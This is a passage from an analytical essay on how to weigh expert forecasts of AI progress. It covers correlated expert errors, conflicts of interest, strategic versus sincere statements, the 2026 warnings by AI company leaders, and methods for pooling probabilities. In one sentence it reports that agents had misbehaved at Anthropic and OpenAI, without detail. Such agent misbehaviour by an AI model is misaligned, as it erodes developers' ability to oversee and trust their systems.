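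Governments then choose which experts to hear. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Mistral and other companies joined world leaders to discuss AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). It makes sense to invite them because they decide what their companies build and release. But as a sample of expert opinion, they have passed through both filters in the worked case, hiring and promotion. These company leaders have what Gizmodo called "the loudest microphones", although Murphy and colleagues meant their more cautious panel to represent the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult.

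Journalists can distort the range of opinion by quoting both extremes too often. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 10 expect AGI within three years, 10 think it will never arrive, and 80 hold views in between. If reporters are eight times as likely to quote a researcher at either extreme as one in between, two-thirds of the people quoted will come from the extremes. Readers will see two opposing camps, although most researchers belong to neither. The people quoted may also be worse forecasters than their peers, as Tetlock found with political experts.

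AI Impacts thinks public predictions about the near future are more likely to be recorded. A prediction for next year makes a better headline than one for 2070, and people can check it while they still remember it. The opinions in a news archive have therefore been selected in several ways, most of which favor people with striking views.

### Why fifty experts may count as three

Experts who repeat one another add less evidence than their number suggests. When the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, members who thought it likely often cited a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's head. He had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". If ten panelists relied on this statement, they would have contributed one piece of evidence about DeepMind's progress and ten opinions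 about whether to believe it.

The statement was fairly accurate about the timing. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about two months after the year and a half had passed, though it was DeepMind that had claimed to be close. Experts who share a source will tend to be right or wrong together.

METR's time horizon is another shared source. Participants in four of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews brought up this kind of measure without being asked, though METR had published its version only about five months earlier. If METR's tasks are unlike real research, as some critics argue, everyone who extrapolates from the results will make a similar mistake.

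The formula for overlapping benchmark questions also works for experts, with *n* as the number of experts and ρ as the average correlation between two experts' errors. It comes from comparing variances. If the variance of each expert's error is σ², the variance of the error in their average forecast is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the experts were independent, the variance of their average would be σ² divided by their number. Setting this equal to the variance for correlated experts gives the effective number of independent experts, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of experts and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50/15.7, or about 3.2.

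| Number of experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 50 experts to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Finding people who make different mistakes helps much more. If 25 of the 50 experts came from companies and 25 from universities, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between the groups, the effective number of independent experts would rise from 3.2 to 6.1. The groups are unlikely to be completely independent, because company staff and academics read many of the same papers, but even partial independence would help.

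These correlations are invented, because nobody can measure the errors in forecasts of AGI until it arrives. Agreement doesn't prove that errors are correlated. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because each can calculate it correctly. But Field and colleagues' participants said that their coworkers tended to think as they did, and selection is a reason to expect a company's staff to share errors. Interviewing 30 more people from that company would make the average more precise without removing their shared bias.

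### Did they join because they knew?

The worked case assumed that all 1,000 researchers had the same evidence. Suppose instead that the 200 who expect AGI soon have studied the latest results closely and the other 800 haven't. The companies would hire the same people, and 60% of their staff would still expect AGI soon. But the staff would be better informed than the field, so a reader who adjusted their 60% back to the field's 20% would discard good evidence.

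Some people probably joined frontier AI companies because evidence had persuaded them that AI would keep improving. Anyone who joined because of the 2020 measurements of how models improve with more data and computing power was acting on evidence that has held up well since. One former employee told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had watched progress continue for years while the arguments against it "just turned out to be false". Someone can be both better informed and more optimistic before joining.

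How employees' forecasts change after they join a company could help separate selection from inside knowledge. If selection explains everything, new employees should arrive with early dates and keep them. If inside knowledge matters, they should revise their forecasts when the company gets important unpublished results. One possible test is whether OpenAI staff who saw early results on reasoning models in mid-2023 changed their forecasts then, more than a year before outsiders saw the first such model. A gradual change unrelated to any results would suggest the influence of colleagues, money or career.

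The LEAP panel could help test for selection effects, since it records where its members work when they enroll and questions the same people repeatedly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Selection can't explain these changes, because the people were the same. The superforecasters, who weren't chosen for their belief in AI, closed about half of the gap with the experts. They may have been responding to the same evidence as the experts or deferring to them.

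Another test would be to track staff who probably didn't join because of a theory about AGI, such as a company's lawyers and accountants, or engineers who arrived when it bought their employer. If the share who expect AGI soon rises after they start, mainly among those who work with unreleased models, they are probably learning something from the models. If it rises just as much among those who never use these models, office culture is a more likely explanation.

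Forecasts that people recorded before they were hired would help most, because they can be compared with both people's later jobs and actual progress. Kokotajlo wrote his largely accurate 2021 forecast before he went to work at OpenAI. He already expected rapid progress, as the selection account predicts, but the forecast's accuracy suggests that he also understood something others had missed. He is only one case, though, and a fair test would compare the dated forecasts of many young researchers who later joined companies with those of researchers who stayed in academia or became critics. Companies would have been selecting for knowledge as well as optimism if the future employees' forecasts were already more accurate. If those employees were merely more optimistic, their forecasts would have beaten the others only when progress was fast.

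## How do money, career and reputation affect what experts say?

Hiring and promotion determine who speaks for AI companies, but a job can also change what a person believes or is willing to say. Staff who own shares in a developer get richer when investors expect fast progress. A critic who has spent years calling language models a dead end would be embarrassed to say that they work after all. Such people may come to believe what suits them, or may say it without believing it.

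### Sincere bias and strategic statements

Motivated reasoning is sincere belief shaped by what a person wants to be true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed a large body of psychological research and argued that people look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find enough of them. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures. Her memories are accurate, so she feels objective and doesn't notice that other memories would have supported the opposite conclusion.

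Motivated reasoning has more room when evidence is weak. An engineer can't go on believing that a model passes a test it keeps failing, but people who want AGI to arrive by 2030, or would prefer 2060, can find respectable arguments for their date. Scientific training only partly protects against this. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* cites research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether it supported the exciting result they hoped for.

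A strategic statement is one that a speaker chooses for its effect on listeners, whether or not he believes it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who has private information and a listener who acts on what the speaker says, when the two want slightly different actions. In the model, the speaker is deliberately vague and reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

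Suppose a developer knows how fast AI progress will be on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. A government wants to guess the value correctly, but the developer wants the guess to be 10 points too high. If the government believed the developer's exact figures, the developer would add 10 to them. Once the government learned to subtract 10, the developer would add 20, and soon the government could learn nothing from the figures.

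Vague statements can still convey information when a developer wants the government to guess too high. Suppose he wants its guess to be 10 points above the true value. The government takes "slow" to mean 0 to 30 and guesses the midpoint, 15, and takes "fast" to mean 30 to 100 and guesses 65. If the true value is 30, he wants a guess of 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers to say "slow" at any lower value and "fast" at any higher value, so he has no reason to lie. But if he wanted the guess to be 25 or more points too high, he would always say "fast", and the government would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

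Motivated reasoning and strategic statements need different corrections. One way to tell them apart is to offer a bet. Suppose a company leader says there is a 70% chance of AGI by 2030, and someone offers him a bet that pays $40 if he is right and costs $60 if he is wrong. If he believes his estimate, he expects to gain $10. If he privately thinks the chance is 30%, he expects to lose $30, so he may refuse.

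Willingness to bet is an imperfect test of sincerity. Someone whose shares are worth millions might treat a lost bet as cheap advertising, while an honest person might refuse because he dislikes gambling. Accepting a bet, as Marcus and Brundage did over Marcus's ten tasks, shows some sincerity, but the person may still be biased.

Accountability can reduce sincere bias if it comes early enough. Kunda describes experiments in which people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their judgments, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A developer could therefore write down, before training a model, which results would change her forecast.

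When a speaker gains from being believed, it helps to ask for evidence that he can't easily fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can withhold information but not lie with models in which they can lie freely. Outside evaluators with access to a company's records would bring AI developers closer to the first case by making it harder for them to lie.

### Evidence from finance, medicine and economics

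Nobody has measured how much a financial stake changes forecasts about AI, but researchers have studied similar conflicts of interest in other fields. One of the closest is in investment banking. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter runs the sale for a fee, and the bank's own analysts may later advise investors to buy the shares. Like AI developers, these analysts may know more than outsiders and have a reason to sound optimistic.

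Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, used 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 to test whether underwriters' inside information or their conflict of interest had more effect on their analysts' advice. In the year after a "buy" recommendation, shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did about 5% worse than the market, while shares recommended by other banks' analysts did about 13% better. Any inside information the underwriters had didn't visibly improve their advice. Lack of skill doesn't explain the gap either, because 12 of 14 banks did better when they recommended companies they hadn't underwritten. Investors partly allowed for the bias, since prices rose 2.7% on an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% on another bank's, but not enough.

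Even with data this good, it is hard to tell whether the analysts believed their own advice. Underwriters tended to recommend shares that had recently fallen. They could have been trying to prop up the price, but an analyst who sincerely thought a share was worth $18 would also find it more attractive at $14. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether strategic behavior or sincere belief was the more convincing explanation, and 23 chose strategic behavior, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. Their answers are informed opinion about other people's motives, so they don't settle the matter. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that conflicted research credibly signaled good inside news that legal liability made too costly to communicate directly. The poor returns count against this argument, at least for the companies in the study.

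Drug research shows that a sponsor can influence results without anyone reporting a false number. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that compared trials paid for by manufacturers with other trials. The 75 studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, according to posts collected by Altmetric. If 50 out of 100 independent trials favored a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would.

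The usual checks for flawed methods didn't explain the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect a study, such as framing the question, choosing the analysis and reporting the favorable results. AI companies can do the same. OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate, and Anthropic's staff survey offered a single answer option for all probabilities below 50%. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. So the data in a developer's report is safer to rely on than its summary.

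Economic forecasters often have more to gain from publicity than from any particular outcome. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who hold identical beliefs but publish different forecasts because the press rewards whoever turns out to be right. Suppose 40 forecasters agree that there is a 50% chance that growth will be 2%, a 25% chance of 1% and a 25% chance of 3%, and that those who get it right share a prize. If all 40 say 2%, each can expect 1/80 of the prize. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of winning all of it, which is worth 20 times as much. Forecasters will keep switching until 20 say 2%, ten say 1% and ten say 3%, so readers will see disagreement among people who all believe the same thing.

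Twenty years of American growth forecasts fit this model fairly well. Independent forecasters, who depend most on publicity, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, while forecasters at industrial companies, who mainly help their employers plan, differed by 0.37. The average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Laster and colleagues found little sign that forecasters favored outcomes that would help their own industry, although earlier research had found this bias in exchange-rate forecasts.

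The underwriter study is most relevant to company leaders who own shares, and the publicity model to anyone who makes a living from being quoted about AI. But the effects may differ in size for AI forecasts. Forecasts of share prices and economic growth can be checked within a year or so, which limits how much an analyst can skew them, while a forecast of AGI in 2040 can help a career for years before anyone can check it. Researchers could adapt the comparison of the 14 banks by asking staff at each AI company to forecast the scores of both their own models and their rivals'. If staff were too optimistic mainly about their own company's models, their employer would be a more likely cause than general enthusiasm for AI.

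### What a biased speaker can tell a listener

A listener can learn something from a biased speaker without knowing whether the bias is sincere. The listener needs to know how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the chance of fast AI progress is 50%. In 100 cases where progress will be fast, a developer predicts fast progress 95 times and slow progress five times. In 100 cases where it will be slow, he predicts fast progress 80 times and slow progress 20 times.

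chance of fast progress after hearing "fast" = 95 / (95 + 80) = 54%

chance of fast progress after hearing "slow" = 5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

The table also shows a critic with an equally strong bias in the other direction.

| What the reader hears | How often, if progress will be fast | How often, if it will be slow | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says "fast" | 95% | 80% | 54% |
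| Developer says "slow" | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Critic says "slow" | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Critic says "fast" | 20% | 5% | 80% |

Expected statements move the reader's estimate by four percentage points and unexpected ones by 30. But the developer gives the unexpected answer, "slow," in only one case out of eight, so most of the time a reader learns little from him.

The political scientist Randall Calvert studied in 1985 how a rational person should use imperfect advice, and found that it can make sense to consult advisers who share their leanings. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. If an adviser who usually favors military action recommends against it, a leader learns something he wouldn't learn from the same advice given by a neutral adviser. Similarly, a government inclined to bet on fast progress could ask an enthusiastic developer whether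 it should hold back, and a "yes" would be a strong warning.

To use this method, the reader has to know which answer serves the speaker's interests. Suppose the developer sometimes says "slow" to discourage new regulation, and does so in 15% of cases where progress will really be fast. Hearing "slow" then lowers the reader's estimate of the probability of fast progress only to 15/(15 + 20), or 43%. Because of this second motive, a statement that would have been strong evidence is now weak evidence.

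Distrust can also make honest people less informative. In an experiment reported in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (2018), listeners partly discounted advice that matched an expert's known bias, as they should. When listeners didn't know whether an expert was biased, biased experts lied more, and unbiased experts avoided advice that might make them look biased, a strategy called "political correctness". A researcher who expects rapid progress might likewise give a later date than she believes, to avoid sounding like a salesperson.

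### The warnings of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Anthropic, the company he runs, had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read the essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO, while others thought its proposals didn't go nearly far enough.

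There is evidence that Amodei was candid at some cost. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the underwriters might have to lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Amodei had also warned a Senate committee about the misuse of AI in 2023, so his concern did not begin with the IPO. He acknowledged in his essay that agents had misbehaved at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

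Amodei kept up his warnings after the shares went on sale. In a second essay in late November, he proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile article, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay like that gives rivals time to catch up. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) analyzes how speakers can sometimes communicate more by visibly giving up money as well as talking. But outsiders can't yet check that Anthropic would otherwise have started sooner.

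Other evidence fits the advertising explanation. A warning that AI is starting to build better AI is also a claim to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect Anthropic because new companies would find them harder to afford. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to win favorable regulation. The warnings didn't stop the IPO, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox's opinion piece *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026). The piece also complains that Anthropic had revised its earlier safety commitments. The valuation was below the $2 trillion in the September headline, but many things can change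 a valuation in two months.

Companies may also have a legal motive for disclosing risks. The securities lawyer John Coffee told Hindustan Times that a company's disclosures, once approved by regulators, limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Companies therefore have a reason to list every risk they can think of, so the mention of a danger in a share prospectus isn't good evidence that the company's leaders expect it.

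Both explanations could be partly right, so it makes sense to judge Amodei's claims separately. The head of an AI company would probably say that AI is advancing quickly whether or not it was true, so that claim should change a reader's mind about as little as the developer's "fast" in the table. His admission that Anthropic's own agents had misbehaved is stronger evidence, because it embarrassed the company and outsiders may be able to check it. His support for regulation is hard to interpret, because regulation could both slow Anthropic down and protect it from competitors.

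The responses can also be judged by what each speaker gave up. Sam Altman said OpenAI would no longer go public in 2026 because of the safety concerns, but the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, so he gave up little. Elon Musk gave up nothing by replying "Dario is right". OpenAI seems to have given up more by restricting the training of Astra-class models, though it shifted most of the computing power to other models.

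Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", seems to have given up more to make his warning. NDTV reported that month that he left before he had earned the right to keep his equity. Someone who only wanted money would have had good reason to stay until the IPO. Wilcox objects that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him, which suggests planning. But someone who sincerely thought lives were at stake would also want publicity. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) points out that alarm about AI can now bring fame and political influence, so his sacrifice doesn't rule out every selfish motive.

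Giving up equity is good evidence that Coxon believes his warning, but much weaker evidence that the warning is correct. People have made large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The Blaze reasonably asks which decisions he thinks put people in danger and what evidence he has. His answers would do more to help readers judge the warning than further proof of his sincerity.

The weight of an open letter from AI company employees depends on how many people could have signed and what the signers risked. Suppose 200 people sign at companies with 10,000 staff in total. That could mean 40% of staff are worried but only one in 20 of those dares to sign, or that 4% are worried and half of them sign. An anonymous survey could distinguish between these cases. Signatures from current employees, who could lose pay or promotion, are better evidence of sincerity than signatures from people who have left and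 sold their shares.

Amodei's later behavior may show which explanation is better. If the warnings were mainly advertising, they should become more frequent before Anthropic raises money and fade when a slowdown would hurt the company. If he is sincere, he should support restrictions even when they make Anthropic lose its lead. The second essay is mild evidence of sincerity because it came after the IPO. But insiders usually can't sell their shares until months after a listing, so he probably still had a reason to want a high share price.

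### Critics, academics and evaluators

Critics also have something to gain. LeCun's company will find it easier to raise money if investors think language models have reached a dead end. A year of disappointing AI models would probably help sell Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*. None of this shows that these critics are insincere, but their usual criticisms are predictable, so readers can learn more from their concessions.

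Sacks, a critic of Amodei, accused Anthropic of exaggeration but conceded that losing control of superintelligent AI and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about". He opposes the regulation that Amodei wants, so his accusation was predictable, and he might have found it easier to dismiss these dangers altogether. His concession is therefore better evidence than his accusation.

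Research funded by a company's rivals is no more trustworthy than research funded by the company itself. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favorable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no known industry funding. Three of the four reviews funded by competing industries had a high overall risk of bias, as did three of the four funded by the sweetener industry and 20 of the 23 with no known industry funding. Readers therefore couldn't have used a general quality check to tell who funded a review.

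Reputation may affect critics more than money does. Laster and colleagues mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after a desktop file of phone numbers, that some forecasters become known for always being gloomy or always being cheerful so that journalists will know whom to call. Extreme views attract attention even when they're wrong. Critics famous for saying that AI has hit a wall and commentators famous for saying that AGI is two years away both have something to lose by changing their minds.

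Academics' incentives can point in either direction. Some depend on AI companies for grants, computing power or access to models, and their students may want jobs there, so they have reasons not to offend the companies. Others compete for public grants by proposing new methods, which gives them a reason to say that current methods won't be enough. This may have affected the AAAI survey's result on scaling, because most respondents were academics. Drug research suggests that shared funding may reduce bias a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

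Evaluators can have ties to AI companies too. The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. But METR takes no money from AI companies, and it has publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey, which one wouldn't expect from an evaluator under Anthropic's influence. The connection is still a good reason for someone with no ties to Anthropic to repeat METR's assessment.

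Forecasters' incentives depend partly on how they are scored. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance does best by saying so. She can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. But if only the top forecaster wins a prize or gets invited on television, she may do better with an extreme forecast that will occasionally beat everyone else's. Panels that publish only their combined forecasts give their members less reason to do this.

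### Why a motive does not show an error

Someone with a reason to mislead may still be telling the truth. In Michaely and Womack's study, 41% of the shares recommended by underwriters' analysts beat the market over the following year, compared with 51% of those recommended by other analysts. The conflict of interest made the advice worse, but an investor who assumed it was always wrong would have been mistaken about 40% of the time.

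A financial interest doesn't always push results in the obvious direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analyzed animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. One possible reason is that a company loses a lot of money if it takes a weak drug into human trials, so it needs accurate results early. AI developers likewise need realistic forecasts when they decide how much computing power to buy. Their internal plans may be more reliable than their public statements, which is another reason to want outsiders to see those plans.

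A reader who distrusts a forecast should move back toward her earlier estimate and no further. If a person with shares in an AI company says progress will be fast, it would be a mistake to treat that as evidence that it will be slow. A reader who does so lets the developer control her beliefs as much as one who trusts him completely, but in the opposite direction.

Motives also matter less when other people can check a claim. Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was good publicity for Anthropic, but a computer could check the proof, so it didn't matter who employed him. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2030 that way, so the forecaster's interests matter much more.

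## How can a reader combine experts who disagree?

After allowing for everyone's motives, a reader may still face a developer who says 80% and a critic who says 20%, and be unable to judge their technical arguments. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one specialist over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

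### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that an outsider can't check them. But an outsider can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge, though an unreliable one, because a well-coached speaker can seem to know more than he does. In AI, anyone can check LeCun's comparison of text with eyesight, but even other AI researchers can't check a claim about an unreleased model, so a critic's failure to rebut it proves little.

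Agreement from a second expert counts only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio:

extra weight = (chance he agrees if the claim is true) / (chance he agrees if it is false)

The ratio compares the chance that a second expert agrees with the first expert's claim if it is true with the chance that he agrees if it is false. A follower who repeats the first expert's claims 80% of the time, whether they are true or false, has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A colleague who looks for mistakes, and agrees with 90% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones, has a ratio of 2. He needn't have worked separately from the first expert, as long as he would have caught some of the errors. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research therefore adds evidence even though METR relied on Anthropic's own records, while a politician who repeats the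 assessment adds none.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since the people who award a degree or a prize are vouching for the recipient. But credentials are little help in this dispute, because Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks, yet disagree about where the technology is heading.

Knowing experts' interests helps a reader most when only one side has something to gain, but in disputes about AI both sides usually do. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because other experts in the field won't expose it. For instance, researchers competing for money may all exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. A company and a university laboratory can disagree about language models and still both benefit if the public thinks AI is important.

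Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for choosing between experts. He argues that laypeople can grade an expert's answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves, because questions get easier with time. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, laypeople can check forecasts of next year's benchmark scores once the scores are out, but they will have to wait much longer to check forecasts of AGI.

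*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the experts won't reliably give a layperson a better-justified opinion. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed and points out that people often can't find the records they need. But a reader who needs a probability can give each expert some weight instead of choosing one to believe.

### Disagreement between equals

The simplest case is when both experts deserve equal weight. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen argues that each should now think the other's answer is about as likely to be right as their own. For probabilities, this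 means averaging the two experts' estimates.

Thomas Kelly has defended standing by your own reasoning when it is correct, even if someone else disagrees. Suppose the evidence supports 80%, and one person reasons correctly to 80% while the other makes a mistake and says 20%. The evidence still supports 80%, so moving to 50% would make the first person's answer worse. The usual reply is that both people feel they have reasoned correctly, so the one who is wrong will also follow advice to stand firm if you are right.

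A reader who hasn't studied the evidence has no independent reasons for a view, so averaging the experts' estimates is a sensible starting point. But she may be better off if the experts publicly stick to their original estimates. If a developer and a critic meet and both move to 50%, a reader who knows that the developer had better data can no longer give the developer's estimate more weight.

Developers and critics often aren't peers, since different kinds of claims about AI require different knowledge. But an academic critic may well be a developer's equal on whether text alone can teach a machine about the physical world. Even peers may not agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

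### Three ways to combine probabilities

**Equal-weight averaging** adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A reader can average the experts' forecasts without any data about the forecasters. The Brier score of the average forecast, where lower is better, is never worse than the average of the individual scores. If one person says 80%, another says 20% and the event happens, they score 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34, while their combined forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was also much more accurate than a typical participant's.

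**Log-odds pooling** converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm, averages the results and converts back:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = average of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Averaging and log-odds pooling give similar answers for moderate forecasts and very different ones for extreme forecasts. If one forecaster says 50% and the other 99%, averaging gives 74.5% and log-odds pooling gives 91%. The stronger pull toward 99% is useful if the second forecaster has good grounds for being nearly certain. But if one says 50% and the other says one in a million, log-odds pooling gives 0.1%, so one overconfident person can almost decide the result.

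Both methods can be too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence. Say three people start at 50% and each finds a different clue that raises their estimate to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three clues could multiply the odds and reach 93%, yet both pooling methods still give 70%. If all three had read the same clue, 70% would be right. For cases in between, the effective number of independent experts can serve as a multiplier:

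combined log-odds = starting log-odds + effective number × average change in log-odds

With a correlation of 0.6, three people count as about 1.4 independent ones, and the combined probability is 76%. In a 2014 study of geopolitical forecasts, Ville Satopää and others found that pooling log-odds and then pushing the result away from 50% beat simple averaging. Choosing how far to push it requires similar questions with known answers, and AI forecasters have few of those.

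**Cooke's method**, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low one 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time. The answers should therefore fall into the four intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the actual proportions over N questions are sᵢ and the expected ones are pᵢ, the analyst computes

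2N × sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the calibration score. Multiplying it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are gives her weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get none.

With ten test questions, the scores depend heavily on one or two answers. These three experts missed equally often at the low and high ends, and their other answers split evenly around the middle value.

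| Answers outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

The expert in the top row gets eight times the weight of the one below because of two questions, if their ranges are equally narrow. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies by setting aside a fifth of the test questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a score that combined calibration with narrowness. Equal weighting did better on calibration alone. Cooke has an interest in the outcome, and these studies asked specialists about their own subjects.

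For AI, an analyst could use next year's benchmark scores as test questions. But scores from the same year tend to rise together, so the method would mostly reward whoever guessed that year's pace correctly.

### A worked question

One question that can be settled later is whether, by 31 December 2027, METR or another evaluator will report a model with an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week for a skilled person. The question is void if nobody has tasks long enough to measure this. A developer says 80%, an academic critic says 20% and a panel of superforecasters says 30%. These forecasts, and the adjustments to them below, are invented to show the method.

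| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80% | 4 | 1.386 |
| Critic | 20% | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Superforecasters | 30% | 0.429 | −0.847 |
| Average | | | −0.282 |

Log-odds of −0.282 correspond to odds of 0.754, which is a probability of 0.754/1.754, or 43%. Simple averaging also gives 43%, because the developer and the critic are equally far from 50%.

**Past error.** The reader can replace each forecast with how often events happened when that forecaster gave similar probabilities. Suppose 60% of events happened when the developer said 80%, 30% when the critic said 20%, and 45% when the panel said 30%. The directions of these errors match earlier forecasts, in which company leaders tended to expect progress too early and panels tended to be too low on benchmarks. The corrected forecasts have log-odds of 0.405, −0.847 and −0.201, which average −0.214, or 45%. The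 correction moves the developer's forecast by 20 points but the combined forecast by only two, because the errors were in opposite directions.

Such corrections need a long record. Even if a developer's 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, six or fewer out of ten will come true about 12% of the time. Over 40 unrelated questions, a 20-point gap between the stated probability and the actual rate would be unlikely to be luck, but no company leader has made 40 unrelated forecasts with stated probabilities.

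**Dependence.** Suppose the critic and the panel rely mostly on the same published research, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.6, while the developer's errors are unrelated to theirs. By the effective-number formula, the critic and the panel together count as 2/1.6, or 1.25 independent forecasters. The developer counts as one. The weights are then 1/2.25, or 44%, for the developer and 28% for each of the others:

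0.44 × 0.405 + 0.28 × (−0.847) + 0.28 × (−0.201) = −0.11, or 47%

**Private information.** The developer has seen models that the others haven't, which may justify giving his forecast more weight. It doesn't justify a separate upward adjustment to the combined estimate, because his 80% already reflects what he knows. For example, he might be three months ahead of the public on a question with a year left to run. If the variance of a forecaster's error grows in proportion to the time still unknown, his is 9/12 of the others', so he counts as 12/9, or 1.33, forecasters. His weight rises to 52%, and the combined estimate to 49%. If he also knew about a new method that gave him a nine-month lead, he would count as four forecasters, and the combined estimate would be 55%.

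The weights are uncertain, so it helps to see how much they matter.

| Weight on developer / critic / panel | Using the stated forecasts | After correcting for past error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 43% | 45% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 53% | 49% |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 36% | 41% |
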